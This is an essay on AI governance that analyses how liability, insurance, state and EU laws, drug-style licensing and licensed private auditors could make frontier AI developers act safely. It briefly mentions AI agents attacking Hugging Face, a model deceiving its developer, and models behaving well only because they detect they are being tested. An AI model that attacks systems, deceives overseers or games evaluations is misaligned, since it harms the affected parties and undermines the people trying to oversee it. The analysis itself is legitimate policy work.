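Having to pay damages can make a developer take into account harm to people it has no other dealings with. Suppose leaving out a filter saves a developer $2 million but creates a 1% chance that hackers will use its model to do $500 million of damage to a chain of hospitals. The expected harm is $5 million, which is more than the filter costs. If the hospitals can't sue, the developer is still $2 million better off without the filter. If they can recover all their losses, leaving it out costs the developer $5 million on average, so it installs the filter even if its managers don't care about hospitals.

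To win, the hospitals would have to find out which model the hackers used and show that it contributed to the damage. Under the usual rule of negligence, they would also have to show that the developer was careless. If victims like them win only one case in five, the developer's expected payment falls to $1 million, so the developer leaves the filter out. Strict liability makes a developer pay even when it was careful. Victims then wouldn't have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to trace the harm to the model.

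People also have too little reason to prevent harm they couldn't fully pay for, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The concern is usually about small businesses and uninsured drivers, but it also applies to the richest companies in the world if a disaster is large enough.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a new model. Releasing it now would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Three months' work would remove the danger, but the company would lose $4 billion in profit.

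| What the owners would pay after a disaster | Average cost to them of releasing now | Cost to them of waiting | Their choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | $4 billion | Release |
| All $10 trillion, if they had it | $10 billion | $4 billion | Wait |
| The $1 trillion the company is worth | $1 billion | $4 billion | Release |
| The same, after insurance for the first $5 trillion | $6 billion, including a fair premium of $5 billion | $4 billion | Wait |

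If *p* is the chance of disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, society should want a delay that costs less than *p × H*. The owners want one only if it costs them less than *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*. In this example, a delay costing between $1 billion and $10 billion is worthwhile for society but not for the owners. If the possible damage rose from $10 trillion to $100 trillion, the owners' calculation wouldn't change. Insurance solves the problem only if an insurer will sell it and charge less when the company delays.

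A company's market value also overstates what victims could collect. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price, counting only issued shares, but it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its owners could lose the whole $1.1 trillion if the shares became worthless, but victims couldn't collect that sum, because nobody would pay much for a company that had just caused a disaster. So the threat of bankruptcy may deter owners somewhat even when it does little to compensate victims.

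### Making developers pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making AI developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes harm small enough to compensate, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took at the same time. He also favours strict liability for advanced AI and compulsory insurance.

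Suppose a release carries a 10% chance of a $100 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The disaster adds an expected loss of $1 billion. To make the developer expect to pay that $1 billion, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. A trillion-dollar company could pay this, which makes the idea a clever answer to Shavell's problem.

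American law is a serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Here, an award of nine times the compensation would be $900 million, and the developer would expect to pay only $90 million for a $1 billion risk. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so the proposal would need a change in the law.

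A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert put it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the right award would be $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. The policy writer Dean Ball, who prefers private certification that shields developers from many lawsuits, objects to letting unpredictable courts set AI policy. Large awards might also deter useful releases, since developers capture only part of the benefits of their products. But governments could reward those benefits directly, without letting developers ignore the risks.

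The hardest objection to answer is that a disaster may come without a smaller accident first. Developers would also have more reason to hide any accidents they had.

Plaintiffs in most of the prominent safety lawsuits of 2026 seek remedies other than compensation. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they want to block further development of the most advanced models. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want financial penalties as well as limits on self-improving AI. If courts grant these orders, control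 over what developers may build will pass from the market to judges.

### Insurers who would rather not

Insurers could in theory make liability work better. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours. Its owner has little reason to pay for that added protection, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research they could all use, and charge careful developers less.

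So far insurers sell very little of this cover. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Even in an ordinary copyright dispute with authors, Anthropic had to pay part of the $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. In its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

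Insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. AIG asked regulators to allow such exclusions but said in November 2025 that it had "no plans" to use them, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion of claims arising from anyone's use or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. State commissioners had reportedly approved over 80% of insurers' requests by April, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

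Insurers may not use the exclusions they file, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. According to the broker Aon, more than 90% of insured AI risk is still "silent", meaning that policies neither include nor exclude it. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will tell clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes AI exclusions.

CSIS, a think tank, calls this "regulating by withdrawal". It may well make businesses more careful about using AI, but it does little to make frontier models safer, because a blanket exclusion applies to models from careful and reckless developers alike. Policies written for AI are more promising. Insurers often price them by running simulations to see how often a model fails, which amounts to an outside audit. But some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer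 can't explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. Insurers first unintentionally covered hacking under general policies, then excluded it, and eventually sold separate cyber policies. AI insurance may follow the same path, and it could become a useful check on accidents costing millions or billions of dollars. There is much less reason to expect it to cover a $10 trillion disaster, because an insurer would need enough capital to pay the claim.

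### OpenAI's postponed listing

Safety fears seem to have affected OpenAI's finances by contributing to its decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026. In September, Altman told *Fortune* that this year would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so because OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*. He added that taking something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable.

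But OpenAI was already considering delaying its IPO before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?* describes a *New York Times* report from June, when SpaceX's shares had just lost nearly 24% in three trading days. OpenAI's bankers reportedly told Altman that he could list in 2026 at a lower valuation or wait until 2027 and aim for $1 trillion. He called the lower valuation a "nonstarter". In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date.

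Disappointing revenue may also explain the delay. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, and hoped to triple that revenue in 2026. Revenue grew 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, which implies about $6.7 billion in the second. Even if the first quarter matched the second, OpenAI would need nearly $16 billion in the fourth to reach $39 billion. Another quarter of 50% growth would bring it close, so these figures don't show that it missed its target, let alone that a miss caused the delay. OpenAI could also afford to wait because it had raised $122 billion in March.

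Most likely, the share market and OpenAI's losses made 2027 attractive for a listing, and the safety incidents then ended any serious chance of an earlier one. Delaying a share sale does not in itself delay the release of a model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra nine days before Axios published Berkowitz and Phifer's report (2026), *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. In October, while it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for tasks such as processing invoices. Staying private also meant that OpenAI did not have to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's, which describes the risks at length.

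There is no public evidence that customers, investors or insurers persuaded OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, though they may have influenced managers who expected trouble after another accident. The clearest outside pressure on an OpenAI release that year came from the US government, which asked the company in June to slow the launch of GPT-5.6.

### When someone else publishes the weights

Market pressure works mainly on companies that keep control of their models and earn money from them. A developer that publishes a model's weights for free has no subscriptions to lose when a stranger misuses a copy. Victims could sue the developer, but they might have to trace the harm to a model that several other people had altered, and the developer could be poor or in a country whose courts won't help them.

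Open models also reduce what a careful company can achieve by waiting. Suppose one developer withholds a model for a year because it could help hackers, and another publishes an equally capable open model after four months. The public gets only four months' protection from a delay that loses the first developer a year's sales, and its investors can reasonably object to the other eight months.

Four months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their software, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. Withholding a model can also delay the open model. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, so a company that keeps its best model private and secure gives them less to copy.

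The market has no single point of failure, which becomes a weakness when one release can cause lasting harm. Suppose five developers could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is about 23%, compared with 5% if only one developer could. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If one of the five committed to never publishing, the chance would fall only to about 19%.

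## Control by government

A law can bind every developer in a government's territory, including those that don't want to be careful. Suppose a law requires each of the five developers to pass an independent check before publishing a model's weights, and the check catches four out of five mistakes. Each developer's chance of wrongly publishing the dangerous model would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance that at least one of them publishes it would fall from about 23% to about 5%.

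Governments can also claim a mandate from their own citizens, and they can demand documents, fine companies and shut them down. But the example assumes that all five developers are within the law's reach, that the check is good and that the government wants it done properly.

### Five levels of power

The weakest power governments have is to require a developer to publish its safety rules and test results. Governments can also require independent audits, order a developer to correct or withdraw a model, forbid any release without a licence, or own the developer.

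| Power | Does it exist for frontier models in December 2026? |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Yes, in the EU and California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Required audits | Not in California, where audits are voluntary; the European Commission can test models itself |
| Orders to correct or withdraw | Yes, in the EU since August 2026; the US has used export controls to similar effect |
| Licences before release | Not in the EU or the US |
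| Public ownership | No leading American developer is publicly owned |

China comes closest to licensing, because companies must pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the public. The assessment is mostly about what the chatbot says, including about politics, and much less about whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

Stronger powers let officials prevent more harm, but they also make officials' mistakes more harmful. A pointless disclosure form wastes a few weeks of staff time, while a wrongly refused licence could keep a useful medical model from patients for years.

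### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act is the strongest of the current laws. It requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Companies that refuse to sign it, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply.

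Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, roughly OpenAI's rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum is about $1.2 billion.

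California's SB 53 relies much more on the developer. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its main duties to developers that earn over $500 million a year and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and internal use. But the law doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for at most $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter.

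The law's definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by stolen weights or a loss of control, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe much more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the clause on deception could cover it, and lawyers could dispute whether it does.

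SB 53's whistleblower rules may be more useful to a board that depends on managers for information. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI's safety committee might learn of a hidden test result this way, though possibly months after the model's launch.

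New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has advanced its own frontier safety bill, SB 315. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presents the three states' efforts as steps towards a national standard. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism".

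The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that Trump and six technology companies agreed that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says the companies endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. Nobody can sue to enforce the accord, though a company that falsely claimed to follow it might break consumer protection law. The Citizen reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

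| Rule | Who writes the safety standard | Who checks | What happens on breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Legislators set duties; experts wrote the code | The European Commission | Fines, restrictions or a recall |
| SB 53 | The developer | California's attorney general and emergency services office | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The developer | A state office in New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
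| White House accord | The companies | An auditor for each company | No legal penalty |

### Why a binding promise may shrink

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine and a lawsuit as well as embarrassment. This is an improvement if the framework stays the same, but the company writes the framework and can reduce its risk by promising less in it.

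OpenAI faced this problem within weeks. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for hacking. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, which the Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

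In May OpenAI replaced the Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework as its binding document under SB 53. There is no evidence that the February dispute caused the change, and OpenAI needed a document for the EU's Code of Practice anyway. But if the Midas Project made the same accusation about a model released today, OpenAI could answer that SB 53 no longer requires it to follow the disputed passage. OpenAI could still be fined for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it was describing.

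A hypothetical company is considering a promise that outside experts will test every model for a month before release. It launches ten models a year and expects to want to skip the test for one because a rival is about to launch. Breaking a binding promise would cost it $40 million in fines, lawyers and bad publicity. If it writes that it "may" use outside experts, it can skip that test and owe nothing. SB 53 doesn't reward companies for stronger wording, so a careful lawyer will recommend "may".

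OpenAI uses that word about outside experts in its newer framework, and its legal department oversees changes to the document. SB 53 also lets a developer publish a changed framework, with a justification, up to 30 days after making the change. On its face, the law would allow a company to weaken a rule and release a model the next day.

The newer framework has some benefits, though critics sometimes treat it as a pure loss. It contains an enforceable commitment not to deploy a covered model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as using AI to interfere in elections, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework's main risk categories in 2025. The EU's code requires signatories to assess the risk of manipulation. SB 53 does not require outside testing.

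A law can limit how far a company can weaken its promises by setting a minimum for each one. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for the state to do this. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would write baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers could promise more than the minimum, but they would still have reason to leave the extra promises out of any binding document.

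### Congress and the states

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law but had argued for over a year about whether to override (pre-empt) state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

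The administration has also discouraged state AI laws without going to court. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican's frontier safety bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate.

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed making the federal rules a "floor", which would let states keep stricter laws. For example, if the federal law required incident reports within 15 days and California wanted them within 48 hours, the original bill would block California's rule,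 while Trahan's version would allow it. But if a state required faster reports and fewer audits than the federal law, a court might struggle to decide which law was stricter.

Industry groups want one national rulebook. Matt Schruers, who leads one of them, argues that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a good argument about ordinary AI products, but SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, which can afford lawyers in several states. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

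Trahan's version has better prospects after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. But Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trump could veto the bill. Democrats would then need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority required in each chamber to override the veto.

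### Slow, ill-informed and easy to influence

Critics of government control usually begin by saying it is too slow. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until 2028 to publish criteria for recognising expert AI auditors. Newsom brought the deadline forward to May 2027, but the leading developers will probably have released several new models by then.

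Governments can act quickly when a legislature has already given officials the power. Newsom's advisers propose that California be able to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect before a judge reviewed it, and the state would have to lift it once the danger had passed. The legislature would first have to create this power.

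Officials who don't understand the technology might also order a halt too late or stop the wrong model. Developers can pay researchers far more than a state agency can, so they will usually know more about their own models. But a regulator needs only enough knowledge to ask good questions and enough power to get honest answers. The same proposals would require auditors to give the state their unredacted findings, which is more than outsiders can demand of OpenAI now.

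Capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulator, is harder to prevent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. An earlier version of SB 813, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law does not create one. The states may have been sensibly cautious, and nobody has shown that lobbying weakened SB 813. OpenAI wants Congress to codify SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A company may support a law because the law is good, but its support is weak evidence that the law would make it do anything it didn't want to do.

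Regulatory capture is less likely when several governments are involved, because a developer that persuades the US federal government still has to deal with the European Union and California. This may partly explain why the companies want a single federal rulebook. But if a regulator is captured, the public has roughly the same protection it would have had without one, and wrongly believes it is safer.

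Even an honest regulator has limited power outside its own borders. The EU can fine any company that sells to Europeans, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded from a developer in another country. Controls on advanced chips reach further because foreign developers need the chips, but these controls have gaps too. In November the US Commerce Department had to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. A US law would still cover most of the strongest models, because a few American companies build them, and it would give the government something to offer in treaty negotiations.

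### What drug approval can teach

Licensing has a long history in medicine. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts evidence that it is safe and effective. The company must also submit its plans before testing the drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to object. A similar rule for AI could cover a model's internal deployment.

The FDA's best-known success was blocking thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies around the world. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it in 1960, so few American families were affected. But the agency approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States before its maker withdrew it in 2004.

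Deaths from delay are harder to see, but economists have tried to count them. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that drugs work, and the number of new drugs each year then fell by more than half. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) blamed the law for most of the drop and found little sign that it had kept ineffective drugs off the market. Others think promising discoveries were becoming rarer anyway, and the decline had begun before the law passed.

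Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, studied a change in the other direction. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Getting drugs to patients sooner saved an estimated 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to unsafe drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and companies later withdrew. Even on the least favourable of these figures, faster review saved two and a half times as many years as it lost. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, so hiring more reviewers may have been a better policy than setting deadlines.

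This evidence is a serious reason not to license every AI model, since the harm most models could do is closer to that of an ordinary drug than to a pandemic. It is a much weaker reason not to license the most dangerous ones. Vioxx harmed people who took it, and its maker could stop selling it, but the harm from one wrongly approved model that led to a pandemic could outweigh the benefits of many faster approvals. Drug regulators also have clinical trials, which measure a drug's effects in thousands of patients, while an AI model may behave well only because it can tell it is being tested.

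*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) suggests that regulators should be less strict when delay does more harm. Regulators usually accept about a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug. The paper calculates that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they should accept a chance above 20%, because patients lose so much by waiting. An AI regulator could likewise let most models through without a licence and reserve long reviews for those that might cause irreversible harm.

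### When the government wanted fewer limits

Each of these powers protects the public only if officials want to use it for safety. Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in early 2026 tested whether they would. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department but refused to let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose.

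Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which could stop other military contractors from working with it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic because they were probably retaliation for its public criticism, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

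The department had a reasonable argument. Unlike the president, whom voters elect to command the armed forces, Dario Amodei holds no elected office. A general can't plan an operation around software whose supplier may object to how he uses it. If a company's private rules could override lawful orders, its managers would in practice control part of national defence.

But the government could deal with that problem by buying from someone else, and it did. Anthropic was only declining to supply its own model for autonomous weapons, not trying to forbid them. The government punished the company for keeping a safety limit by threatening its other business as well. Other developers may reasonably conclude that announcing such limits is dangerous.

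SB 53 wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. OpenAI's nonprofit may not have been much of a check either. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to reveal whether the Foundation's safety committee had reviewed the company's agreement with the department.

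Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. The ban came less than four months after the same administration punished Anthropic for restricting its models too much. The two decisions could be consistent, since a government may want powerful AI for itself and not for foreigners. But the ban protected the public only if the danger was real, and outsiders could not judge whether it was.

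A good licensing law would reduce this risk by listing the permitted reasons for an order, requiring officials to publish as much of the evidence as they safely can, and giving the developer a quick appeal. It would also keep the regulator separate from departments that buy AI. These provisions would give judges specific rules to enforce, though they would not stop a determined president.

The government would have another conflict of interest if it owned part of the industry. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion. If a regulator blocked a release and OpenAI lost 2% of its value, the government would lose about $850 million on paper. That is small compared with the federal budget, but a president who had boasted about the investment might pressure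 the regulator.

Public ownership could give citizens a share of AI's profits, and that is a fair aim. But a 5% stake wouldn't give them much control, because it is too small to choose the board. OpenAI also hasn't made clear whether its contribution would be new stock or shares from existing holders such as the Foundation. If the Foundation gave up its own shares, the charity would fund the whole gift and OpenAI's other investors would lose nothing.

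Officials can also be too friendly with a company they don't own. In November Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board of the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned during a national security scandal. Their administration decides which chips Nvidia may export to China.

### Licensed private overseers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey it. The aim is to use private expertise without leaving companies to judge themselves.

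Suppose the government decides that no model may have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. A developer can choose a licensed overseer that charges $20 million and relies on laboratory tests, or one that charges $8 million and monitors how customers use the model. If the government's own checks show that models under the cheaper overseer exceed the limit, the government revokes that overseer's licence, and the developer has to find another overseer or stop offering its model. Overseers would therefore compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the government's limit, which they couldn't relax themselves.

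SB 813 creates a similar but voluntary system. California will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk, and each will propose its own methods. Under the text published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. The main incentive is that if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a suitable audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might therefore pay for an audit only if it expected a good result.

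The developer also pays the auditor, as it would under Hadfield and Clark's plan. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who reports too many faults may not get next year's contract. Rif Saurous of METR told California's legislators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, as quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

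*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests how to remove much of that pressure. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers and the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI auditors face the same temptation to please a client, though an AI model's goals are much harder to measure than a factory's pollution.

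Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on Newsom's November recommendations, which would move California closer to her model. The recommendations would make testing compulsory and let the state revoke an auditor's licence. The state would also consider assigning auditors itself. California's legislators would have to turn the recommendations into law.

Few organisations can test frontier models well, so a government might hesitate to revoke an overseer's licence, much as regulators hesitate to close a large accounting firm. The government also has to measure the result it wants. It can count deaths from self-driving cars and compare the overseers' records after a year, but a year without an AI-assisted pandemic would be almost no evidence that the overseers had kept the risk below 1 in 10,000.
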